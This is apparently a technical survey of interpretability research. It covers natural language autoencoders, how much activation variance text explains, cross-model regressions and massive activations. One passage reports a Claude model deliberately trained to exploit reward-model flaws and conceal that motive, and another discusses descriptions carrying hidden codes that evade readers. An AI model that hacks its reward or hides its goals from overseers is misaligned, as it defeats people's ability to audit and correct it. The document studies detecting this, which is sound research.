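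An independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B supports this reading. After the warm start, the round trip had an FVE of 0.35, while the reconstructor reached 0.61 when given Claude's descriptions. The verbalizer was evidently much worse than Claude at writing descriptions the reconstructor could use, even though the verbalizer had the activation and Claude had only the text.

The 0.61 figure is more relevant to how much text explains. It comes from a short description by a writer who never saw the activation, although the reconstructor still had the target's weights. It is about twice the share that Barenholtz's static embeddings explained, but the models, texts and scaling all differ, so the two figures can't fairly compare descriptions with word vectors.

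A later test in the same setting replaced Claude's descriptions with the exact last 64 tokens of each text, and the reconstructor explained 81% of the variance. If this holds on new texts, at most 19% depended on anything earlier than those tokens, and some of that may instead come from the reconstructor's fixed prompt or an imperfect fit. The published sample texts are only about one to two hundred words long, so earlier context could matter more in long documents.

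### Why 0.6 to 0.8 isn't the share explained by the text

The verbalizer generates its description from the activation it is supposed to explain, so it can include the details that matter most for that particular vector. The description then reflects the target model's processing as well as the text, even if every statement in it is true of the text. In an ordinary regression from text, the text representation is chosen without knowledge of the activation.

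A description could also carry numbers in a form that no reader would notice. Suppose a vector has d dimensions that vary independently, with Gaussian values of equal variance. The number of bits needed to encode it with a given FVE is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}$$

Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions. If their variance were spread evenly across those dimensions, an FVE of 0.75 would take 3,584 bits. Real activations would need fewer because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, 500 arbitrary tokens can carry about 8,600 bits, so a meaningless string could be enough to reach that FVE.

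Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by changing the wording of descriptions while keeping their meaning. Paraphrasing, shuffling the passages and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Shortening a description or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. So the autoencoders probably don't depend on exact wording. In early runs without the warm start, however, some descriptions turned into garbled text while FVE rose.

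A description that survives paraphrasing can still be false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand a description correctly. Suppose the verbalizer consistently swaps "France" and "Japan". A reconstructor that swaps them back will produce the same vectors, so every reconstruction score stays the same even though human readers see the wrong country name.

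Denamganaï tested for private conventions of this kind by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different family of autoencoders. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did no worse than the original reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that the descriptions relied on some private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with both the original reconstructor and an independent one.

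### Very different descriptions with nearly the same score

The replication on Qwen2.5-7B used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used, and reached an FVE of 0.70. The researchers then changed Claude's warm-start descriptions to see how much the result depended on them.

In one version, every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help distinguish one activation from another, and it takes up limited space in the description.

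In another version, Claude was instructed to make false statements about each text, but it still usually quoted the final word correctly. The table compares this version with the ordinary warm start and two later variations, one that used the last 64 tokens as the description and one that kept only the last paragraph of Claude's description.

| Warm-start description | FVE from the warm-start text | Round-trip FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
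|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best description | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Last 64 tokens | 0.81 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Last paragraph only | not reported | 0.67 | not reported |

The autoencoders' final scores are almost equal, although their descriptions are very different. The one that started with quotations learned to write loose imitations of the text that got most details wrong but often got the last token right. The one that started with false statements hardly ever wrote a plausible claim, yet its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary autoencoder's. In the ordinary autoencoder, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

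One likely explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct details. The last paragraph of a description usually deals with the end of the text, and removing it damages reconstruction far more than removing the others. This fits the earlier evidence that activations retain information about the current token even in deep layers. False claims can also help if they vary systematically with the text. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text concerns Korean history.

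Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found some evidence for this second explanation. Removing true claims from a description increased reconstruction error the most, but removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false claims. The trends were noisy, so a claim's effect on the error is only a weak guide to whether the claim is true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions produced by the four open autoencoders that Anthropic released. Given only a description, another model picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

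When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, such claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96 during training. The relationship may not be causal, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. Still, neither result suggests that a higher FVE makes descriptions more accurate.

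Lek and colleagues also show that a description can be informative without improving the score. With the description z given, the lowest possible expected error for unit-length predictions is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert$$

The minimum reconstruction error depends only on the mean of the activations that share a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, just as all four directions do. The minimum error stays at 2, so training doesn't reward including this information.

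Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Denamganaï's experiments are consistent with this. Models that read Qwen's descriptions could usually tell which conversation an activation came from, but were much worse at choosing between a true account of the conversation and close variants with one or two false details. A language model judge using the descriptions achieved only 12% of the possible improvement over a baseline with mismatched descriptions for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100% when it used the transcript itself.

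### Descriptions invented without the activation

Researchers used competition mathematics to compare real descriptions of activations with ones that a model could invent from the text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B about 900 school-level problems and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then used Anthropic's autoencoders to describe the activation just before the answer, hoping to find the intermediate steps of the calculation.

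Some descriptions mentioned a sensible method or an intermediate value. For a question about the slope of a line, Gemma's description included the right formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. But a model could guess all of this from the problem and the answer. The researchers found that the real descriptions had no lower reconstruction error than descriptions invented from the problem and answer could reasonably achieve.

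One of Gemma's wrong answers shows the difficulty. The problem was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description of its activation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number of which 561 is the smallest, and this seemed to reveal the mistake. But Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten descriptions that it had to invent from only the problem and the answer.

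Invented descriptions are a useful baseline for reconstruction in general. Their writer has no access to the activation, so the reconstructor's score on them measures how much a description of the text and answer can predict. Only the amount by which real descriptions beat this score is evidence that seeing the activation helped. The researchers suggest counting how many invented descriptions it takes before the best one matches a real one. But picking the best by reconstruction error uses the activation, so a fair baseline for explained variance would choose the description before measuring the error.

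The test also shows how much FVE can depend on the choice of texts. Among the easier problems that Qwen answered correctly, only 10 of 39 reconstructions were closer to the activation than a single constant vector was. Much of the error came from a shift common to all the problems. After the researchers corrected it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions were closer than the constant vector.

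Qwen's reconstructions therefore carried information about which problem it was solving. But when the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstructions carried almost no information about the change. An FVE of 0.75 on varied text can come mainly from large differences in features such as topic and format, which hardly vary within a set of mathematics problems.

### Does the description add anything to the input?

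Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked a similar question about two older methods. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into another run of a language model, which then answers a question about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens in a text.

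The questions in the main benchmark were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues compared both methods with an ordinary language model that was given the text but no activations. They also trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from activations at layer 15, then gave a language model only the reconstructed text. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six kinds of question.

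| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text, no activations | 0.64 |
| LIT, activations of all tokens | 0.64 |
| Text rebuilt from all tokens' activations | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes, one activation | 0.38 |
| Text rebuilt from one activation | 0.31 |

The comparison favors Patchscopes, which got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. When Li and colleagues restricted it to a single pair of layers, its average accuracy was about 0.10. They concluded that a method can do well on this benchmark just by recovering the input and answering from a language model's knowledge. The benchmark results don't show whether either method works that way.

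Li and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the answers reflect the knowledge of the target model or of the model that gives the answers. They trained the target on biographies of people with made-up names and attributes, and neither method could read these facts from its activations. They then trained the answering model on similar biographies. Its average accuracy with LIT was 0.24 when the target had learned the facts and 0.27 when it hadn't, so the target's knowledge made no clear difference. Guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

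Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders. Training on reconstruction error rewards these autoencoders for using the activation, but the concern still applies because the verbalizer is a full language model with its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also noticed that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. The texts they used were too long to copy in full, but the last 64 tokens gave a score of 0.81, so copying part of the input could still produce a high score.

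Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that their descriptions do more than this. Their description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions to vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. So the reconstructor can turn at least some changes in wording into changes in the activation that affect the output. Šekrst and Geld point out that such an edit might work just by supplying its own content, as a new instruction in the prompt would.

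Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover the hidden motive without access to the altered model's training data. The autoencoder's training data didn't mention the flaws, but its verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it could have drawn on knowledge in its own weights, much as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

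Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer of the same model often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention the scoring model. This fits earlier research, which had found the relevant feature at the middle layer but not at later ones. The difference between layers makes it less likely that the verbalizer's own knowledge is the only source, because there would then be no obvious reason for the layer to matter.

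Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case in which descriptions gave a model more usable information than the text did. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the text and was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions had made explicit information that Qwen couldn't report from the text, though a more capable model could infer it from the text alone.

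## How much depends on which model reads the text?

Word vectors, sentence embeddings and written descriptions all leave some activation variance unexplained. This may be because they omit details of the text, or because the activations depend partly on which model reads it. To separate the two, researchers give several models the same text and regress one model's activations on another's. The variance that the regression explains on held-out texts comes from the text or from computation the models share. The remaining variance is an upper limit on the model-specific part.

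### What a cross-model regression measures

The prediction for target model A is a linear function of model B's activation at the same place in the same text:

$$\hat h_A = W h_B + b$$

An unrestricted map from B's activations to A's could explain almost 100% of the variance in A's, because B's activations identify the text and the text determines A's activations. The model-specific part therefore depends on the kind of map as well as on the two models. Researchers usually choose linear maps, which can rotate and stretch B's activations but can't carry out new computations on them.

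Suppose a text has two independent properties, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If model A's activation holds the product uv and model B's holds u and v separately, a linear regression predicting A's activation from B's has an R² of 0, because the product is uncorrelated with both u and v. The R² is 0 even though B's activation contains all the information needed to compute uv.

R² is 1 if both models compute the product, but also if both copy u from the text, so a linear map can't distinguish shared computation from shared content. Adding the current token and word vectors to the regression helps, because anything B predicts beyond them is less likely to be a simple copy.

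The score also needs a baseline, and the natural one is a second training run of the same architecture on the same data with different random initial weights. The two runs may store the same information along different directions, but a linear map can correct for that. The variance it still fails to predict comes from chance differences in training and the limits of the regression. If a second run predicted 80% of the variance and another company's model predicted 60%, only the 20-point gap could be due to differences in design, size or training data.

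Few reference levels of this kind have been published for large language models. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes a suitable design. It uses ten training runs for each of three training objectives and compares every hidden layer across all 45 pairs of runs with the same objective. The comparison is based on distances between activations instead of a regression.

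*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The probabilities became more alike early in training, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged. Agreement was also higher for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. If activations behave similarly, the reference level will depend on the model's size, the stage of training and the kind of token.

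### Stitching and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Long before researchers studied large language models, they asked whether different networks share representations. In model stitching, they use a learned connector to join the early part of one network to the late part of another, then test whether the combined network still works. Most of the early work used image networks.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applied the method to language models of different sizes from the same family, using a linear map with an offset. The stitched models predicted the next token nearly as well as the originals, which is evidence that models trained on the same data share features. But they didn't fully match the larger model's performance.

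Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the representations of independently trained models converge as the models get larger. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that the extent of this convergence is disputed.

Schiekiera and colleagues cite that work and a 2025 paper by Jha and colleagues on translating between embedding spaces as evidence that diverse models share a low-dimensional structure of meaning. But translating sentence embeddings is a narrower test than predicting activations, because an activation also has to support predicting the next token.

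### How well does one language model predict another?

Ognev and colleagues ran the regression on a large scale, using four models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion parameters. They read the residual stream at about 85% of each model's depth. Because the models split text into different tokens, "1989" might be one token for one model and two for another. The researchers therefore extended each model's window of tokens until all four covered the same text, then compared the activations at the last token of each window. In 93% of cases, a single token was enough.

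Ognev and colleagues fitted ridge regressions on 1.7 million positions for all twelve combinations of source and target model, and the average fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.61. With so many examples, overfitting can hardly have affected the result. However, the models' individual dimensions don't correspond. When the researchers matched each dimension with its most similar counterpart in another model, the median correlation was only 0.14, so most of the shared structure lies along different directions in each model.

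The other 39% can't be called model-specific without a second training run for comparison. Some of it may also be shared in a form that a linear map can't use. Ognev and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for all four models, and its cross-model reconstructions had an average FVE of 0.73, higher than the linear map's for every pair. But that comparison favours the dictionary, because its active entries depended on activations from all the models, including the target, and the scoring used the scale of the target's own activations.

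They also trained separate autoencoders on different models and paired each dictionary entry with its closest match. The median correlation was 0.45. It was only 0.77 for two autoencoders that started from different random weights but were trained on the same Qwen3 model, so the method can create disagreement by itself.

A smaller regression in *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) gave a lower figure, an R² of 0.30, when predicting the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B from those of Llama-3.2-1B on 50 simple factual questions. Shuffling the pairs gave −0.24. The paper presents this as confirmation that the relationship is real, and the difference between the scores supports that, but the negative score is also a sign of overfitting, so 0.30 probably understates the overlap. The paper also cites Armstrong and colleagues (2026), who found an R² of about 0.50 with 817 questions and models of up to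 eight billion parameters, and 0.68 for models from the same family.

Schiekiera and colleagues studied eight larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns, they correlated the similarity of one model's activations with the average similarity across all layers of the other seven. When each noun appeared in a fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning, the correlation averaged about 0.80, compared with about 0.21 for fastText word vectors. Squaring these gives shared variance of roughly 64% and 4%, so the models agree on far more than these word vectors capture.

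They then fit a ridge regression that combined the other models' similarities with those from fastText and BERT. Its average R² on held-out nouns was 0.57. Adding the target model's own answers about which words go together raised this to 0.59, so those answers added little that was specific to the target. These R² values are for similarities, so they aren't comparable with Ognev and colleagues' 0.61.

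The result also depended heavily on the surrounding text. For the same nouns in Qwen2.5-7B, the average R² across layers was 0.70 when the prompt asked what the noun meant, but 0.09 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that Qwen organises nouns differently from other models.

### Does the overlap change with depth?

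In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five models with between one and two billion parameters. Four were transformers. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which has no attention and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. They gave all five models the same short texts, averaged each model's activations over each text, measured the distances between these averages within each model, and correlated those distances across models.

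The correlation was at least 0.90 at the embedding layer, 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network, and about 0.65 at the final layer. Gabriel and colleagues don't count the embedding-layer correlation as evidence of shared processing, because texts with words in common will be close together in any model. The rise between the middle and final layers fits the idea that models become more alike as they prepare to predict the next token.

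The low scores in the middle layers may be partly due to the measure. In those layers of the four transformers, two principal components accounted for 98 to 99.8% of the variance, so the distances depend mainly on those two directions. The models' activations could be similar in all other directions and still get low scores.

Linear maps were also worse in the middle layers. Gabriel and colleagues tested whether a text's mapped activation was closest to the target model's activation for the same text, out of 32 held-out texts. It was for about 82% of texts at the final layer but only 56 to 67% in the middle, compared with 3% by guessing. Each map was fitted on only 128 texts and had up to 2,048 inputs, so it could easily overfit. The most accurate map, at 97%, connected Mamba with a transformer, even though Mamba's distances matched the other models' least well. A different architecture can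 evidently arrange much of the same information differently.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports an even sharper change with depth. Its maps between models worked only near the top of the network, even when fitted on about 1.55 million token pairs. The test fed the mapped activations into the target model's output matrix and checked the resulting answers. This may favour the top layers, because the output matrix is designed for their activations.

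Other results suggest that middle layers are less model-specific than late ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), middle layers gave the most consistent signal across models. In an earlier version of Ognev and colleagues' experiment, the shared dictionary's cross-model FVE was 0.65 halfway through the models and 0.60 at 85% depth. The studies use different models, texts and scores, so they don't establish which layers are more model-specific. Measuring held-out R² at every layer with the same models and texts would give a much clearer answer, especially alongside a second training run.

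The texts used to fit a map also affect its score. Gabriel and colleagues built a common space for their five models from eight kinds of prose. On kinds of text outside those eight, it worked for 90% of commands and lists but only 30% of mathematical expressions. In a separate comparison, adding program code and non-English text to the fitting data raised the success rate on those kinds of text from 45% to 84%. Much of the failure that had first looked like a difference between the models was therefore due to the choice of fitting texts.

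### Using one model's activations in another

A high R² suggests that one model could use another's activations in place of its own. Zhang and Xin (2026) tested this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's, taken about two-thirds of the way through each model. The two models use the same tokenizer. With activations rescaled to length 1, the map had an R² of about 0.88 and an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

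They then gave both models 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning and inserted the smaller model's translated activations into the larger one. The table shows how often the larger model's output contained the right answer.

| What the larger model received | Right answer in output |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.3% |
| A small amount of the translated activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
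| Translated activations instead of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, scaled up to normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from other questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0% |

When Zhang and Xin added a small amount of the translated activations to the larger model's own, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the larger model's activations with translated ones eliminated almost all its correct answers, and translated activations from the same question did no better than those from other questions. Reinserting the larger model's own activations didn't change its score, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the drop.

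The replacement test is more informative. The larger model answered few questions to begin with, and both models had read the same question, so the smaller one had little to contribute. But the collapse after replacement shows that a map can capture 88% of the variance and still lose information the model needs to answer.

Activations from one model can sometimes be translated for use in another. Ognev and colleagues encoded one model's activations with a dictionary shared across models, decoded them for a second model, and inserted the results there. The second model had no part in choosing the active dictionary entries. Replacing its activations with their mean makes it much worse at predicting the next token. On average, the decoded activations avoided 94% of that damage, compared with 95 to 97% for reconstructions from the second model's own activations. However, they changed its predictions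 about twice as much as those reconstructions did.

Several differences could explain why this worked. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on all the models together, inserted the activations later in the network, and tested ordinary next-token prediction instead of multi-step questions. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* reports that Armstrong and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.07) between a map's R² and how often it corrected the target model's behaviour, which also suggests that R² is a poor guide to usefulness.

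### What untrained networks have in common with trained ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. If the same structure appears in both trained and untrained networks, training isn't necessary for it. It may come from the text, the architecture, or both.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the models' weights before training and weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also had a language model describe the autoencoders' dictionary entries and tested how well the descriptions predicted where each entry was active.

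In many settings, the trained and random models had similar description scores, and the autoencoders explained a similar share of variance in both. The gap in description scores was smaller in larger models.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent embedding. The description scores fell to about chance, and the autoencoders often explained much less of the variance. A random network with consistent embeddings keeps different tokens distinguishable, and a few tokens make up much of any text. An autoencoder can therefore do well by learning entries for common tokens, whether or not the network was trained.

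Trained and random models did differ in what activated the entries. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, most entries responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison between trained and untrained versions of Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on the updates that attention and feedforward networks add to the residual stream. With one exception, the autoencoders explained 80 to 90% of the variance in the trained model, and about the same share in the untrained one. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that training gives the vectors a structure better suited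 to producing language but doesn't make them more regular.

The argument that the untrained model's vectors aren't just noise relies on an estimate that an autoencoder with 32 active entries could explain only about 6% of the variance in 512 independent Gaussian numbers. This estimate is too low, because keeping the 32 largest numbers in each vector by magnitude, instead of an arbitrary 32, would explain about 32%. The share observed for the untrained model is far higher than 32%, so the argument still holds.

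In the trained model, Solinsky and Pakhomov also found entries that marked plural nouns and affected whether the model produced "is" or "are", which is grammar an untrained model hasn't learned. Variance can also be distributed very differently in trained and untrained models. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, one principal component accounts for 93% of the variance after training but less than 5% in randomly initialised copies, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

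These autoencoder FVE scores measure how compressible each network's activations are, not how well one network's activations predict another's. Two networks can be equally compressible and have little else in common. It would be better to regress the trained model's activations on the untrained network's. The R² would show how much of the variance is predictable without any learning, and the gain from a second trained model would show how much learned structure the two trained models share.

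Even agreement between trained models can come from simple properties of the text. Gabriel and colleagues compared how the five models arranged eight categories of text, such as questions and factual statements, and found an average correlation of 0.81. When they shuffled the category labels separately within each model, the correlation was still 0.63. They attribute this remaining correlation to properties such as word length and rarity, which affect every model in similar ways.

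### The same text before and after fine-tuning

A closer comparison is between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, which has been trained further on a smaller and usually more specialised set of texts. The two models have the same architecture and tokenizer, and usually very similar weights. If both are given the same text, any difference between their activations beyond rounding error must come from the fine-tuning.

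*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 text samples unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions.

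The researchers used a version of Patchscopes to translate the average differences into words. The words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "cat" and "tiger" for a model that had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers added the differences to a fine-tuned model's activations during an unrelated conversation, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

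To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent identified the general purpose more than twice as well, and specific details over 30 times as well, as agents that could only ask the models questions.

A cross-model R² could miss this effect completely. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the activation for every text:

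$$h_{\text{tuned}} = h_{\text{original}} + \delta$$

If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, the regression's constant term b absorbs δ, and the original model's activations predict the fine-tuned model's with an R² of 1. Even so, δ alone could show what the fine-tuning was about. The average differences in the study are shifts of this kind, except that they vary between the five positions.

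These traces are probably unusually strong because the training data was so uniform. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. They warn that such narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning, such as chat training. The result shows that a difference between models can be easy to read even when the text is unrelated to it, but it doesn't show that all fine-tuning leaves such clear traces.

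### When one model reads another's text

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested a model on text it wrote itself. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They compared its final-layer activations, recorded as it wrote 128 tokens for each caption, with the image model DINOv2's representations of the actual pictures.

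The comparison between Qwen3 and DINOv2 used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same items as similar. The score is high here if captions with similar activations in Qwen3 belong to pictures that DINOv2 also represents as similar. It changed in a regular pattern as Qwen3 wrote, over four phases in which the model produced a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled relevant facts, and finally described the scene.

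Wang and colleagues then had a second model, OLMo3-7B-Think, write its own responses, and ran both sets through both models. The phases disappeared whenever a model read the other's responses. For example, the same Qwen3 text produced clear phases in Qwen3's activations but not in OLMo3's. Wang and colleagues concluded that the phases depend on how a model processes its own output, not on the text alone.

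The first part of this conclusion is well supported, because the comparison changes the model and keeps the text fixed. The second part needs qualifying, because Qwen3 would have the same activations for exactly the same prompt and response, whoever had written them. The effect depends on how the text suits the reading model's weights. A closely related Qwen model might show the same phases when reading Qwen3's text, and testing one would show how specific the phases are. The alignment score doesn't measure variance, so the phases could involve only a small part of the activations.

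Other results from the same experiment show that the text also matters. As Qwen3 read more of OLMo3's responses, the alignment of its averaged activations with the pictures rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the decline came from claims that conflict with what Qwen3 has learned. For example, OLMo3's response to a caption about the Poolbeg Generating Station in Dublin placed the station near Toronto. OLMo3's activations matched the pictures better when it read Qwen3's responses than when it read its own.

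## Does explaining variance mean explaining what the model uses?

In Zhang and Xin's experiment, a map that explained 88% of the variance still eliminated almost all of a model's right answers. This can happen because pooled R² weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while the model's output may depend mostly on other directions.

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. A text representation that predicts the first direction perfectly and the second not at all leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained, so its R² is 0.99. But if the model's answer depends only on the second direction, the representation predicts nothing that affects the answer. A representation that predicted only the second direction perfectly would have an R² of 0.01, even though it would capture everything in the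 activations that affects the answer.

R² uses variances as its weights, but the harm that errors do to the model's predictions depends on other weights. For small errors, the increase in next-token loss is very roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k s_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[(h_k - \hat h_k)^2\big]$$

where $h_k$ is the activation's value along principal component k and $s_k$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) puts the same idea as a product, in which a direction's importance is its variance times its sensitivity. Using R² as a measure of importance assumes that all directions are equally sensitive.

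### One direction with most of the variance

Researchers find something close to the 99-to-1 example in many language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance the first principal component explains at each layer of Pythia-160M and of three copies with random weights. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Where they read the activation | Trained model | Untrained copies |
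|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5 to 4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4 to 4.6% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9 to 5.0% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92.4 to 93.3% | 3.7 to 4.9% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1 to 4.6% |
| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 4.1 to 4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9 to 4.1% |

The last row describes the activation after the model rescales it for the output matrix. So the component that dominates the middle layers accounts for little of the variance in the vector that determines the next token.

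The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early feedforward layers produce them, and later positions attend strongly to the tokens that carry them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a token's attention weights must sum to 1, so a sink receives the weight when no earlier token is relevant.

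A few tokens can account for most of the variance. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in a hundred is shifted by 50 units in a fixed direction. The shift adds about 25 to the variance (0.01 × 0.99 × 50²), so that direction holds about 96% of the total. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms in Qwen3-8B-Base, the first component's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

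The component contains little information about the content of a text. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise topic, sentiment and emotion from the activations of eight models. Removing the component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and classifiers that used only the component did little better than guessing.

But the models do depend on this component. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average, the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect.

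Replacing the value with its average at the same token position left Llama's loss unchanged and barely affected GPT-2's. So the later layers in these two models need the component to have its usual value for that position, which doesn't depend on what the text says. The position average wasn't enough in Qwen, where the loss was still 4.4.

The component also matters earlier in the model. Removing it from the output of one early feedforward network in Llama raised the loss to 10.9, close to the 11.8 it would get by giving all 128,000 tokens equal probability. Restoring the component halfway through the model barely lowered the loss, so the layers in between must have depended on it.

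### What outliers do to a reported share

A high R² can be misleading in Llama-3.1-8B. By default, the model's first token is always the same start marker, and the outliers occur almost only there. From Delisle and Tan's figures, we can calculate that a predictor using only whether a token comes first, with no information about the words, would have an R² of about 0.96 in the middle layer.

Excluding the first position solves the problem in some models but not others. The table gives the first component's share of the variance in the middle layer.

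| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In Gemma, the share falls to 14.9% if one also excludes the tokenizer's other special tokens. In Pythia and Qwen, the outliers also occur at later positions, so researchers would have to exclude activations by their norm.

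If a study reports the first component's share $w_1$ and how well the text predicts it, $R^2_1$, readers can work out the score for everything else:

$$R^2_{\text{rest}} = \frac{R^2 - w_1 R^2_1}{1 - w_1}$$

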